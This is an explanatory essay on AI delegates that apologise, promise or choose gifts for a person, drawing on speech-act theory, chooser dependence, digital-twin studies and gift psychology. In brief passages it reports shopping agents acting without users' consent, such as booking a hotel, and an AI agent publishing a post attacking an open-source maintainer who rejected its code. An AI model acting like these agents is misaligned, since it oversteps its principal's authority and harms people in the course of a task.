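# Apologies, promises, votes, gifts and moral commitments when an AI makes them for a person

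## Why the same choice can be a different act when someone else makes it

An AI delegate is an AI system that chooses, writes or acts in the name of a particular person, the principal. For much of what people do, it hardly matters who chooses. If a delegate reorders the usual coffee or moves a dental appointment, the principal gets everything they wanted. Apologies, promises, votes, gifts and moral commitments are harder to delegate, because part of their value, and sometimes whether they have happened at all, depends on a particular person having decided on them. Philosophers, economists and lawyers were studying that dependence long before machines could write convincing letters, and most of the concepts needed to think about AI delegates come from their work.

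In an invented example, Ines tells her friend Marek that she will help him move flat on Saturday, then forgets. On Saturday afternoon Marek writes to ask where she is, but she is walking in the hills and can't be reached until Monday. An AI delegate with access to her account looks up what she has written on similar occasions and replies that she is so sorry, that she got the weekend wrong, and that she will come on Tuesday and carry whatever is left. Ines would have written exactly the same reply if she had seen his message.

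Marek then has the same words on his phone that Ines would have sent him. Those words are the output, which is whatever an act leaves behind (a text, a purchase, a marked ballot), no matter who produced it. Having the output doesn't mean that Ines has apologised. On Saturday afternoon she doesn't know that she let anyone down, and she has not yet regretted anything or decided anything about Marek.

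### Who does which part

Apologies, promises and similar acts have four parts: deciding to do it, composing the content, delivering it, and carrying out any commitment it creates. People have always delegated some of these parts. A florist delivers flowers, a card company writes condolences, and a secretary may do both the writing and the delivering. Ines's case is unusual because the delegate also made the decision, leaving her only to carry out the commitment by handling the boxes on Tuesday.

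The sociologist Erving Goffman divided the role of speaker in a related way. In his scheme, as *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) describes it, the animator produces the talk, the author constructs the words, and the principal is socially responsible for what the words convey. A press officer who reads out a minister's statement, drafted by an aide, is only the animator. Ines is the principal of the message to Marek in Goffman's sense too, since Marek will hold her to it, even though she took no part in producing it. Responsibility for the words and the decision to issue them usually belong to the same person, which may be why ordinary language has one word for both, but they can belong to different people when a delegate is involved.

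Schuster's *The principles of German civil law* explains that an act of agency expresses the agent's own will, which is meant to take effect as if it were the principal's. Someone who only transmits a declaration is a messenger (*Bote*), not an agent. The distinction also works for AI delegates if a messenger can be a person or a thing and may have some freedom in the wording. A messenger passes on a decision the principal has already made, while a representative makes the decision in the principal's name. On the facts given, Ines's delegate was her representative. If she had called home from the hills and said "tell Marek I'm sorry", it would have been her messenger, even if it had picked every word.

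The same software can both compose a person's words and act as their representative. *Speak for Me* (2026) describes a delegate that attends meetings in its user's place. One component, the Controller, decides what to convey, and another, the Generator, turns that decision into a sentence in the user's style. The Generator only composes, and its instructions include the line "You are a wordsmith, not a strategist." But the Controller is also software, so whenever it decides a point that the user has not decided, the system as a whole acts as a representative. A colleague could not tell from the finished sentence whether the user or the Controller had decided the point.

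### When words count as an act

Apologising and promising are speech acts: things that people do by saying words, and that come off only under certain conditions. The standard account of those conditions goes back to lectures that the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave at Harvard in 1955. Austin (1962), in *How To Do Things with Words*, began from utterances such as "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow". A person who says this in the right setting is not reporting a bet. Saying it is making the bet. Hence such utterances are neither true nor false, though they can go wrong in other ways, and Austin listed what has to be in order:

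- **A.1** There is an accepted conventional procedure for the act, with a conventional effect.
- **A.2** The persons and circumstances are appropriate for that procedure.
- **B.1** Everyone taking part carries the procedure out correctly.
- **B.2** They carry it out completely.
- **Γ.1** Where the procedure is designed for people with certain thoughts, feelings or intentions, those taking part have them.
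- **Γ.2** They afterwards behave accordingly.

Austin gives the Γ conditions a Greek letter because failing them has a different result. If an A or B condition fails, the act misfires and is void. If a Γ condition fails, the speaker has abused the procedure, but the act stands. Someone who says "I promise" without intending to keep the promise has still promised, but in bad faith. Austin objected sharply to treating promising as an inward, spiritual event, because that would give every cheat the excuse that he never meant it.

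A common complaint about an apology written by AI is that the machine feels nothing. This complaint falls under Γ.1, the condition that speakers have the feelings their words express. It is weaker than it looks, because someone who says "I congratulate you" resentfully has still offered congratulations. The message to Marek has a more basic fault. Austin argued that only persons can perform actions, and that in these cases the one who utters the words must be the one who performs the act. In speech, the voice shows who that is. Writing doesn't, so people sign it. But a delegate with access to Ines's account can put her name under anything, so her signature no longer shows that she performed the act.

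Two of Austin's examples bear on delegates. In one, a man nobody has chosen for the job walks up to a ship, smashes the bottle and declares that he names her the *Mr. Stalin*. He has not named the ship, even if *Mr. Stalin* was the intended name. An act can therefore be void when its output is exactly right. In the other, an anxious parent says of a child, "He promises, don't you, Willy?" Willy has not promised unless he says "I promise" himself. Austin made the same point about betting. He could describe another man's bets, but the other man had to make them himself.

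It may still be possible for a delegate to apologise for someone else. The man in the ship example failed only because nobody had appointed him. The procedure for naming ships allows for an appointee, and agents buy houses and sign leases for other people every day. Apologising to a friend may or may not allow for one, since procedures differ between kinds of act. The procedure could also change. Austin thought the limits of any procedure were vague, and allowed that people sometimes start new ones and get away with it, like the footballer who first picked up the ball and ran. At present, though, it is hard to point to any accepted convention by which one adult appoints another, let alone a program, to apologise in her place.

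Austin wondered whether "I am sorry" is the same as "I apologize". If "I am sorry" is partly a report of how the speaker feels, then the delegate's message is also false on Saturday, because Ines does not yet feel sorry, though it may become true on Monday.

### How closely a delegate can copy its principal

Developers build a delegate from records that people already leave behind. *CloneMem* (2026), a benchmark for "AI clones", lists diaries, social media posts, direct messages and emails. Developers can put this material in a large language model's prompt, the text it reads before it answers. They can add retrieval, which searches the archive for relevant passages for each reply. Or they can fine-tune the model, which means adjusting its internal weights by training it on the person's writing.

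In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used prompting and retrieval to imitate one co-author from ten years of that person's messages. The co-author's friends and colleagues then chatted with two hidden partners and judged which was the co-author. With the real co-author and the system as partners, the judges picked the co-author in 13 of 20 rounds. When a friend took the co-author's place and impersonated them, the judges picked the system over the friend in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs significantly from chance with so few rounds. The study therefore can't show that the system passes for the co-author, but it makes it easy to believe that Marek would suspect nothing.

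Sounding like someone is different from choosing as they would. Most of the evidence on choices comes from digital twins, which are models fitted to one person's data to predict what that person would say or choose. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared twins and humans on 164 new outcomes across 19 preregistered studies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, and the same model with no personal information scored 0.734. Across people, the correlation between a twin's answers and its human's averaged 0.20.

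A digital twin can be fairly accurate while capturing little about its particular person. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Much of the accuracy in such studies comes from predicting the average. In a dataset where the same people answered the same questions twice, 61% of the variation in deviations was stable. Most of that stable part was specific to one person on one question, such as a liking for jazz or a strong dislike of cilantro, and the models recovered only about a tenth of it. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, similarly found that twins can reproduce the average effect in an experiment while giving little information about who departs from it.

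The best simulations do much better than this. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and added survey answers. In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the simulations matched 72.8% of people's answers on the General Social Survey. Always guessing the most common answer would have matched 59.3%, and the participants themselves matched 79.5% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later. The simulations therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between those two figures. They probably did better than those in the other studies partly because the survey asks about politics, religion and family, which a long interview helps to predict. Ahn and colleagues also found that twins did far better on policy questions than on the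 rest. Park and colleagues also tested economic games played for real money, in which a participant decides how much to share with or entrust to another player. These games were the closest thing in the study to acts that one person does toward another, and in them the richer simulations did no better than ones based on demographics alone.

A twin might well predict that Ines would apologise to Marek, if only because nearly anyone would. The harder problem for delegates would remain even if all these numbers were perfect. We can therefore assume a delegate that always knows what Ines would have done.

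### The best chair in the garden

The economist Amartya Sen noticed that knowing what people would choose can mislead someone who is choosing for them. In the usual theory of choice, a person ranks the states she might end up in and picks the highest one available. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argued that preferences may also depend on how the choice is made, including who makes it. Chooser dependence means that how good an option is depends on who chooses it.

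Sen's example is a guest at a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. She is delighted if the host steers her to it, but if she is free to choose, she takes a plainer one and leaves the best for someone else. Sen distinguished the culmination outcome, here only who sits where, from the comprehensive outcome, which includes how it came about. The guest's reasoning is sound because she has steady preferences over comprehensive outcomes, in that she likes sitting in the best chair but dislikes being the person who grabbed it.

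A host who wants to please her might have a complete record of every garden party she has attended, in which she passes over the best chair every time. If he takes this as a preference for plain chairs and seats her in one, he gives her the chair she would have chosen for herself, but she would have liked a better one. A better record of her choices would not have helped him, because the one he has is already accurate.

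Choosing the chair for oneself makes the option less valuable because it looks greedy, whereas choosing to apologize oneself plausibly makes the apology more valuable. One kind of added value is what T. M. Scanlon calls demonstrative value, which an outcome has because it shows the chooser's own feelings, attention or judgment. Gifts are the clearest case. Sen's framework doesn't determine whether a change of chooser raises or lowers an option's value. The chair example shows only that the value can change, and that a person's own choices need not reveal the change.

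### What past choices leave open

Let v(x, i) be the value that the principal, Ines, places on option x when i chooses it. Her archive contains choices she made herself, so an observer can learn from it how v(apology, self) compares with v(silence, self), where "self" stands for Ines. On Saturday afternoon, the delegate has to compare v(apology, delegate) with v(silence, delegate), and the archive contains no examples of that comparison.

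Suppose the archive shows that Ines let someone down twelve times and apologised each time. Here are two sets of values she might have, in arbitrary units.

| | Values A | Values B |
|---|---|---|
| v(apology, self) | 10 | 10 |
| v(silence, self) | 2 | 2 |
| v(apology, delegate) | 8 | −3 |
| v(silence, delegate) | 2 | 2 |

Under Values A, Ines cares most that Marek should not spend the weekend thinking she abandoned him. She would slightly prefer to write the apology herself, but 8 is well above 2, so the delegate should send the message. Under Values B, she cares that when she tells a friend "I'm sorry", she means it. Finding out on Monday that a program had expressed her remorse before she felt any would be worse for her than two days of Marek's annoyance, so the delegate should stay silent.

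Both columns fit the archive perfectly, because in both of them apology beats silence by 10 to 2 whenever Ines herself is choosing. They still fit equally well if we allow for mistakes and moods. In the usual statistical models of choice, the probability that she apologises depends on the gap between the two "self" values, which is 8 in both columns. Every possible record of her own choices is therefore equally probable under A and B, so by Bayes' theorem no such record, however long, can change the odds between them. More generally, if a set of values fits a person's record of their own choices, changing the "delegate" numbers in any way leaves the fit unchanged.

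The delegate still has to decide on Saturday whether to send the message. If p is the probability that Ines has Values A, sending it has an expected value of 8p − 3(1 − p), and silence has a value of 2. Sending is better when p is above 5/11, or about 45%, but nothing in the archive can change the estimate of p.

Any use of past data assumes that certain differences do not matter, so a sceptic can fairly say that the logical problem here is just the old problem of induction. But some of these assumptions are safe and others are not. When we use Ines's past Saturdays to predict what she wants this Saturday, we assume that the date does not matter to her, and we have no reason to think that it does. A delegate that simply does whatever its principal would have done assumes that v(x, delegate) ranks options just as v(x, self) does. This is surely close to the truth for coffee and dental appointments.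 For apologies the assumption needs support, because we have plenty of reasons, from garden chairs to little Willy, to think that people care who apologises. We cannot get that support from the record of Ines's own apologies.

The more obvious reply is that the options are badly described, and that each description should include who makes the choice. "An apology that Ines sends" and "an apology that her delegate sends while she is away" are then two different options, and we can call the second one z and ask Ines how she ranks it against silence. Sen made essentially the same move when he treated options as comprehensive outcomes, which makes his guest an ordinary maximiser. The reply is correct, and it shows that decision theory can handle delegated acts. But it adds no evidence, because it only renames the unknown v(apology, delegate) as v(z), and the archive still contains no instances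 of z.

The reply does point to three kinds of evidence about the "delegate" rows of the table. Ines can say in advance what she would want done in such cases. She may have let other people act for her, such as a sister who signed a joint card or a colleague who made her excuses, and been grateful or cross about it. She can also ratify what the delegate did, that is, approve it afterwards. Enough of this evidence could distinguish Values A from Values B.

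Each of these methods has problems. An answer about an imaginary apology may not match what she feels on Monday with Marek's reply in front of her. She may ratify the message only to avoid telling Marek that she never sent it, which would hurt him more than the original silence. Data on how other people feel about delegated apologies would help set p when nothing else is known about a person, but it has the same problem as digital twins, whose predictions rely on the average person and miss much of what is particular to the individual.

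Asking Ines directly has another effect, which is peculiar to acts of this kind. The more specific the question is to the case, the closer her answer comes to being the decision. If the delegate asks "How do you feel about delegated apologies?", the delegate is still a representative, but with better information. If Ines gives a standing instruction, such as "if I miss something, say sorry for me", she has decided on a whole class of apologies, though she has yet to regret anything in particular. And if the delegate could reach her in the hills to ask whether Marek should have an apology from her today, and she said yes, she would have made the decision herself. The delegate would then be her messenger, and v(apology, delegate) would no longer be the value that mattered.

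## A gift chosen by an AI

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explained demonstrative value with an anniversary present. In *The Significance of Choice* (1986), he wants to have a present for his wife on the day, and he also wants to have chosen it himself, because it will then reflect his feelings about her and his thoughts about the occasion. He grants that letting her choose would be a better way to get her what she would like most. Like Sen's garden chair, this is a case of chooser dependence, but here the person wants to be the one who chooses.

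Scanlon distinguishes three kinds of value that people can find in having an outcome depend on their own choice. The most ordinary is predictive value, which he also calls instrumental. He generally wants to order his own food in a restaurant because his response to the menu is a good guide to what he will enjoy. That value drops if he is drunk or too eager to impress his companions with his French. It also depends on how good the alternatives are, so in an exotic restaurant he may eat better if a friend who knows the food orders for him.

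For Scanlon, choosing his wife's anniversary present himself has demonstrative value. It would show that the day matters enough for him to spend time on the choice, that he remembers what she likes and is attentive to it and concerned about it, and that he has the imagination and skill to find something unusual and amusing. He feels the same about furnishing his apartment and even about writing his own lectures, though a decorator or a talented graduate student might do better. Symbolic value concerns a person's standing. Where people normally choose for themselves unless they are incompetent, leaving a choice to someone else can look like an admission of incompetence. Scanlon might therefore order his own dinner, even if he orders badly, to avoid admitting in public how little he knows about food.

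Scanlon allowed that these kinds of value may overlap and that there may be others. He later renamed the second kind, calling it "representative" value in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), he wrote of "representational" reasons, again using presents for loved ones as an example.

Demonstrative value can be negative, and then a person has reason to want someone else to choose. Scanlon might prefer not to be the one who decides whether a job goes to his friend or to a stranger, because nobody could then take the outcome to show how he judges their merits or weighs merit against loyalty. In a later paper, he adds the case of Sophie, whom a guard forces to choose which of her children will live. It would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because the result could not then have seemed to show that she loved one child more.

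The better an AI delegate predicts a person's choices, the less useful it is when that person doesn't want the outcome to reflect his preferences. Suppose a grandfather has one good watch and two grandsons. Leaving the decision to an AI would help only if the AI did not resemble him. If it were his digital twin, the grandson who got nothing could reasonably treat its pick as evidence of what his grandfather thought of him. Tossing a coin would be kinder, because the result would not depend on the grandfather's preferences.

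### From a list of ideas to a parcel at the door

Suppose Ines, whose delegate apologised to Marek while she was in the hills, now needs a present for his fortieth birthday. She can hand over as much of the job as she likes. The Business Times reported in *Who picked this gift?* (2026) that shopping agents such as Meta's Muse build a shortlist from a budget and a few facts about the recipient, then narrow it down, and can also buy the gift for the shopper.

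In the lightest form of delegation, the AI lists twenty gift ideas and Ines picks one. She leaves some of the imagining to the AI, since she might never have thought of that idea herself, but she may leave it little else. In *Last-minute panic?*, Spencer-Elliott (2025) asked ChatGPT for ideas for presents for her father, and it suggested £6 mugs with "DAD" on them and a chocolate hamper. After she added that he likes Chelsea football club, jazz and staying in southwest London, it suggested Sunday lunch at the 606 Club in Chelsea. The idea was new to her, but it depended on what she knew about him.

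*AI gift-giving, gossip surveillance and the tyranny of Spotify Wrapped towns*, from the newsletter Links I Would Gchat You If We Were Friends, describes how an assistant called Ollie suggested gifts to the newsletter's writer. Ollie asked her a series of questions about her grandmother, who was bedridden with Alzheimer's disease, and then suggested a stuffed koala that plays a personal message. For people she knew less well, it suggested a potted plant or a box of chocolates.

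Both writers supplied the memory and attention themselves through what they typed, but givers can now skip that part too. *What to know before using AI agents for holiday shopping* (Iowa Public Radio, 2026) reports that one of the first things Muse offers a new user is to connect their email and calendar. With access to years of Marek's messages, Ines's delegate could find that he has been looking for a certain record since his student days. Its twenty ideas would then not draw on anything she had noticed about him. She would do as much of the picking as before, but much of the gift's demonstrative value would already be lost at the first step. Whether the delegate works from Ines's own knowledge of Marek may therefore matter more than how many of the steps it takes over.

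At the next degree, the AI narrows the twenty ideas to three. Ines still decides, but she can't see what it discarded, and she loses the chance to come across something and know at once that it is right for Marek. Spencer-Elliott felt this loss when she wanted knitwear for her mother, and after some bland suggestions she went back to browsing. Ines can still refuse the AI's suggestions, and refusing well can take a good deal of knowledge about the recipient, even when it takes no imagination. In Quartz's *I tried using AI to shop for Christmas gifts*, the reporter described her family to ChatGPT at length, and it recommended a "smart" skipping rope for her mother, who is over sixty and has had two knee surgeries.

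If the AI picks a single present, Ines only has to approve it. A retail analyst in CTV News' *Canadians are turning to AI for holiday shopping but plenty aren’t sold* describes a final check like this before an AI agent buys something. If Ines considers whether Marek would like the present, she makes the choice partly her own, as people do when a shop assistant suggests the right thing. But if she approves it without thinking about him, what she knows about him doesn't affect the choice, and the present shows little more than that she decided to give him something and was willing to pay for it.

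By this stage the delegate is also predicting what the recipient will like. That is no loss if it predicts better than the giver does, because predictive value is always relative to the alternatives. For a close friend, there is some reason to doubt that it does, since a good present often depends on tastes peculiar to the recipient, and digital twins mostly miss these.

When the AI has the most freedom, it buys the present and sends it without asking, and Marek receives a parcel with Ines's name on the card. She may have forgotten his birthday and learn of the present from his thank-you message. If she once told the AI never to let her miss his birthday, she showed then that he mattered to her, but the parcels that follow each year add no further evidence of it. If she never gave such an instruction, it is doubtful that she has given him anything, even though she paid for the present. Iowa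 Public Radio mentions users whose agents acted without their consent, in one case by booking a hotel, which would not count as the user's decision to travel.

Symbolic value doesn't disappear at any fixed step, because it depends on what other people expect. Nobody thinks less of Ines for asking around for ideas. Some might think less of her for leaving the whole choice to software, but if most people did the same, it would stop suggesting that she couldn't choose a present herself. The present would still show no more about her than before. The loss of symbolic value is probably worst when someone else sets up the agent. If a grandmother's children arrange for software to choose her presents to the grandchildren, she is in the position of Scanlon's teenagers, who feel humiliated when their mothers insist on choosing their clothes.

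Shoppers become less willing to delegate in roughly the order of these steps. In an Accenture survey of 4,048 US consumers, which ConsumerAffairs reported in *Nearly 3 in 10 shoppers trust AI more than themselves*, 73% were open to collaborating with a shopping agent, 58% would let one complete tasks for them, 22% would let it decide what to buy, and 8% would let it buy independently. People don't seem to be cautious mainly to protect the demonstrative value of their presents. If they mainly wanted their presents to show their own judgment, they should have been much readier to delegate their own shopping, but the Accenture respondents were about as open to using an agent to shop for friends (38%) as for themselves (37%), and only slightly less open to using one for a spouse (31%). People also have other reasons for caution. One shopper told CTV News that letting an agent pay was going too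 far because he was hesitant to give it his payment details.

### What the recipient notices

People say it's the thought that counts, and they seem to believe it. Zhang and Epley (2012), in *Exaggerated, Mispredicted, and Misplaced*, asked 44 visitors to a Chicago science museum to predict how much a friend would appreciate different birthday presents, on a scale from 0 to 10. They predicted 7.4 on average for a present the giver had chosen with care and 4.5 for one picked almost at random. Their predictions differed by about as much between a present the friend liked and one the friend disliked, so they expected thought to matter roughly as much as the present itself.

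Zhang and Epley then asked other visitors about real presents. Among people who recalled a present they disliked, appreciation correlated strongly (0.80) with how much thought they believed the giver had put in. Among people who recalled a present they liked, the correlation was −0.14, not significantly different from zero. In a second experiment, the researchers changed the order of the questions. For liked presents, the correlation was 0.01 when they asked about appreciation first and 0.62 when they asked about the giver's thought first. Recipients of a good present apparently do care how much thought the giver put in, but they don't consider it unless something prompts them.

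The third experiment used actual gifts. It put 336 visitors into pairs, and one member of each pair chose a tote bag, a deck of cards, a pen, a keychain or a magnet for the other. The researchers told some givers to think hard about the choice and others that they could choose at random, and the recipients knew which. To make the same small gifts look good or bad, the researchers first showed everyone either a dull wooden ruler or a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with swinging metal balls. Between friends or relatives, careful choosing did not increase recipients' appreciation of a gift that looked good, which averaged 7.07 after a careful choice and 7.47 after a careless one. When the gift looked bad, careful choosing raised average appreciation from 5.74 to 7.38. Between strangers, it made no difference.

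The thought behind a gift therefore seems to matter mainly when the gift disappoints. Ines's delegate can save her the effort of choosing a present, and she won't miss having made that effort if Marek likes it. But if he doesn't, he is likely to wonder how she chose it, and she will have no good answer.

These experiments probably understate how much thought matters, though. The recipients knew that an experimenter had told the careless givers not to think, so a careless choice revealed nothing about how the giver felt. A friend's careless choice can reveal something, because the friend was free to think about the present. The experiments also had only about twenty pairs for each combination of conditions, and a keychain given at a museum matters less than an anniversary present.

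In a Japanese study, *Gift Giving with AI Assistant*, Ioku and Watamura (2026) recruited 567 people from a crowdsourcing platform and compared AI gift recommendations with human ones, both for close friends and for "hi-bye" friends, whom one greets in passing. Givers were more likely to use an AI's recommendation for a hi-bye friend than for a close one. Recipients were less grateful for a gift from either kind of friend when they knew that an AI, rather than a person, had recommended it.

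The givers' caution fits earlier work. In *Gift giving in the age of AI*, Fu, Dose and Dimitriu (2024) report five studies showing that social closeness affects the use of AI gift tools through what givers expect a present to signal about the relationship and how well they expect the tool to match the recipient's preferences. These two expectations are close to Scanlon's demonstrative and predictive value, although they come from consumer psychology.

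In both of Ioku and Watamura's conditions the giver had taken advice, so the fall in gratitude must have something to do with the adviser rather than the giver's failure to think of the present unaided. If Ines rings Marek's sister to ask what he wants, she goes to some trouble, and the idea comes from someone else who cares about him. Prompting a chatbot takes less trouble and involves no one else. But people may also simply dislike the use of AI to choose gifts, in which case the effect could fade as they get used to it. Comparing two kinds of adviser can't separate these explanations.

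The result is also consistent with Zhang and Epley's. Telling people that an AI recommended their present makes them think about how the giver chose it, much as the reordered questions did. If nobody tells Marek that the delegate chose his present, he will probably be as grateful for a good one as if Ines had spent a week finding it.

Other evidence suggests that many people wouldn't mind being told. In a survey discussed in RetailWire's *Holiday shopping SantaGPT*, a majority of Americans said they don't care whether AI suggested the presents they receive. Most people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) took someone's use of AI in a relationship as a sign of effort. But someone who doesn't mind can still be a little less grateful, and only the Japanese study measured gratitude.

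### Is a better present a better gift?

A present is for the person who receives it, so concern with what it shows about the giver may seem a little vain. Rupert Wesson, a director of the etiquette company Debrett's, told Spencer-Elliott that "the process of present buying is less important than the result" and saw no shame in getting help from anywhere. Economists make the objection more precise. Joel Waldfogel, a panellist in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Does AI Help Reduce Wasteful Holiday Gifting?* (2022), published a well-known paper in 1993 that compared what presents had cost with what their recipients would have paid for them. If Ines pays £50 for a scarf that Marek values at £30, £20 is wasted. A delegate that knows his taste better than she does could prevent most of that waste.

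Psychologists have found that givers overrate their own ideas for presents. Steffel, Williams and LeBoeuf (2016) summarise research in which givers expected recipients to be equally happy with a present they had asked for and one the giver had thought of. Recipients preferred what they had asked for, and they cared more than givers did about whether a present was practical to use.

But this evidence also supports asking people what they want, which is the surest way to find out, or giving them money, which may be the next surest. Scanlon conceded that his wife would choose better than he would, but he still wanted to choose. Waldfogel's method can't show that Scanlon was mistaken, because Waldfogel asked recipients to leave sentimental value out of their answers.

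Suppose the delegate would find Marek something that he values at £45 as an object, while Ines would find the scarf, which he values at £30. The scarf is the better present if her having chosen it is worth more than £15 to him. It surely isn't if he is a colleague whose name she drew in the office gift exchange, and the objection is then correct, but it may well be if he is an old friend. This comparison also assumes that the delegate would find the better object. It often failed to do so in the trials by Spencer-Elliott and Quartz, though newer models with more information would probably do better.

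It is less clear what the extra £15 would be for. Marek's belief that Ines chose the present does not seem enough to explain it. Suppose her delegate finds the record he has wanted since he was a student, and she tells him that she spent a month going round the shops. He is delighted. If only his belief mattered, nothing would be missing. But he values the effort he thinks she made, and if he later learned the truth, he would say that there had never been a real kindness, even while he believed in one.

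The act of choosing doesn't explain it either. Someone who grabs a mug at a petrol station on the way to the party has chosen it in person, but the choice shows little beyond their hurry. Attention looks more promising, though the evidence concerns givers more than recipients. In their last experiment, Zhang and Epley paired 150 museum visitors with strangers and again had the givers choose either carefully or at random. Givers who chose carefully felt closer to the recipient than those who chose at random (3.70 against 2.62 on a scale from 0 to 10). They expected the recipients to feel closer too, but the recipients did not (3.31 against 3.41).

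Zhang and Epley suggest two reasons why care might affect the giver. People may infer from their own effort that they must like the other person, or they may grow closer by imagining that person's point of view. If the first explanation is right, any AI tool that saves effort would also reduce closeness somewhat, but under the second, a tool that asks good questions could do no harm, or even help. In Links I Would Gchat You If We Were Friends, Ollie asked the writer whether any pillows or blankets comforted her grandmother, and the writer remembered an animatronic dog that the old woman loved. Fu and colleagues found that givers were more attracted to tools that could hold this kind of conversation, especially when choosing gifts for close friends.

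Research on creative work suggests the opposite. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) found that using AI reduced the love and authenticity people saw in work they had made. Lower effort might also contribute, since people tend to value what they have worked hard on. A better test would have givers answer an AI's questions about the recipient before it chose the present.

But attention can't be the whole answer. Ines might think about Marek every day for a fortnight, come up with no ideas, and let the delegate buy the record based on his old messages. Thinking about him may have helped their friendship, but Marek would have received the same record without it. Scanlon wants his attention to affect which anniversary present he gives, so that a husband who knew his wife less well, or cared less, would have given her something else. Lunch at the 606 Club meets that condition, because a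 daughter who had never noticed the jazz might have given the mug. The record fails it, even if it is the better present and Marek never asks how Ines thought of it.

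## An apology to a partner written with ChatGPT

Marek can enjoy the record no matter who found it for him. An apology, though, is useful only for what it does between the person who did the wrong and the person who suffered it, so how much of an apology ChatGPT can take over depends on what apologies do.

### What an apology changes

In *What Goes On When We Apologize?*, Bennett (2022) gives the example of a person who was once wronged by a friend. The person knows that the friend is sorry, trusts him not to do it again, and thinks the friendship has survived, but can't feel entirely good about him because he has never apologized.

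This example is a problem for the most natural theory, that an apology reassures the victim by giving evidence that the wrongdoer has changed. The speaker already has that evidence and still feels that something is missing. What counts as good evidence also depends on the people involved, but we know roughly in advance what a full apology must contain. Bennett lists seven elements: the wrongdoer speaks to the person they wronged, admits responsibility, credibly commits to not doing it again, shows remorse, offers to make amends, behaves humbly, and keeps all of this in proportion to the wrong.

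Bennett also rejects a theory he attributes to Jeffrie Murphy, that wrongdoers lower their victims' moral status and apologise by lowering their own. Following Jean Hampton, he argues that a wrong never reduces anyone's moral status, so an apology has no lost status to restore.

Bennett's own account starts from the idea that people keep a certain distance from a wrongdoer for a while. By apologising, the wrongdoer joins them by distancing himself from what he did. Bennett calls this an expressive action, one whose form fits the feeling behind it, as kneeling in church fits reverence. A sincere apology has two effects on what people have reason to do. Others can resume normal relations with the wrongdoer without compromising themselves, and the victim gains a special right to hold him to account for keeping his undertaking. Bennett thinks the first effect requires real remorse, but the second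 may follow even from a grudging apology.

The message Ines's delegate sent to Marek could not have had the first effect, because Ines did not feel remorse yet. It may have had the second, depending on whether giving the delegate access to her account made her answerable for its messages.

### Can a chatbot apologise for itself?

Chatbots often apologise. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) gives several examples. When a user complained that a wrong answer had cost them $130, Microsoft's Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that". When a user asked Google's Gemini why the surgeon in its story was a man, it blamed "a subconscious bias on my part". *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) distinguishes empathic apologies, which focus on the harm and express sympathy for the victim, from explanatory ones, which explain how the mistake happened. Chatbots can produce both, so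 their apologies look far more serious than a bank's recorded message about a delay.

To judge whether they are, Magnus and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of what he calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Several match Bennett's elements. Others are that the person apologising has the standing to accept blame, names the moral principle at stake and shares it with the victim, and isn't merely saying what someone told them to say. Smith meant the list as an ideal, and a good apology can lack some of the features, so a chatbot could fall well short of the list and still have apologised.

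Magnus and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by asking what an apologiser must be capable of. The linguistic requirement is that speakers express attitudes they have about themselves, and a model does not gain first-person beliefs just by picking up first-person sentences from other people's writing. The moral requirement is that apologisers be accountable for what they do and able to commit to behaving differently.

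The linguistic argument depends on a disputed view of what goes on inside a model, and Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that other philosophers think models have something like beliefs. Part of the moral argument is dated because it assumes that chatbots forget each conversation when the user closes the window. That was normal for free versions from 2023 to 2025, but it isn't true of an agent with lasting memory. Such an agent could record a commitment and act on it later, which is at least a start on Bennett's second effect.

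Their better argument is that chatbots apologise when a user complains, whether or not the complaint has any basis. If a person did this, we would say they were placating us. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) criticised Reuters, CNBC and other outlets for reporting that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had "apologized" for generating non-consensual intimate images of minors. Grok had written the apology because a user asked for one, and it would presumably have written a defence of its conduct if asked for that instead.

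Some philosophers defend pretending that a chatbot makes assertions, because this can help us learn about the world. Similarly, we can use "Orion's belt" to point someone to a patch of sky without believing in the hunter. Magnus and colleagues reply that we learn nothing about the world by pretending that a chatbot apologises, and only add to a story about the chatbot. They allow that this would change if a chatbot apologised more for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. Its apologies would then be informative, though more like a warning light.

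A person may still be in a position to apologise for harm done by software. Willison (2026) recounts that Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an AI agent, which then published a post attacking him for "prejudice". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that the agent's anonymous operator says he neither asked for the post nor read it beforehand. He later wrote to Shambaugh, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The "if" makes this a poor apology by Smith's standard, which calls for unconditional regret. But the operator was the right person to apologise, because he had set the agent running and sent it messages such as "Respond how you want", and Shambaugh can reasonably ask him what he has changed since.

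ChatGPT has wronged nobody in a quarrel between two people, so even if it could feel remorse, it would have no standing to apologise for what one of them did to the other. That leaves the possibility that a person apologises by sending words that ChatGPT wrote.

### Jamie and Kia

Battisti (2025) builds his argument in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI* on an imaginary couple arguing by text message. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reads the replies it generates, and sends them to her. The replies are better than anything Jamie could have written, and they match what Jamie intends. Kia is persuaded and the quarrel ends.

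Jamie decided to make peace, delivered the messages, and will have to keep any commitments they contain. ChatGPT only wrote the messages. It seems to be a messenger, whereas Ines's delegate was a representative that made the decision for her. Many people would feel that Jamie has done something wrong, even though there would be little to object to if only the decision mattered. Battisti considers three explanations and finds each insufficient.

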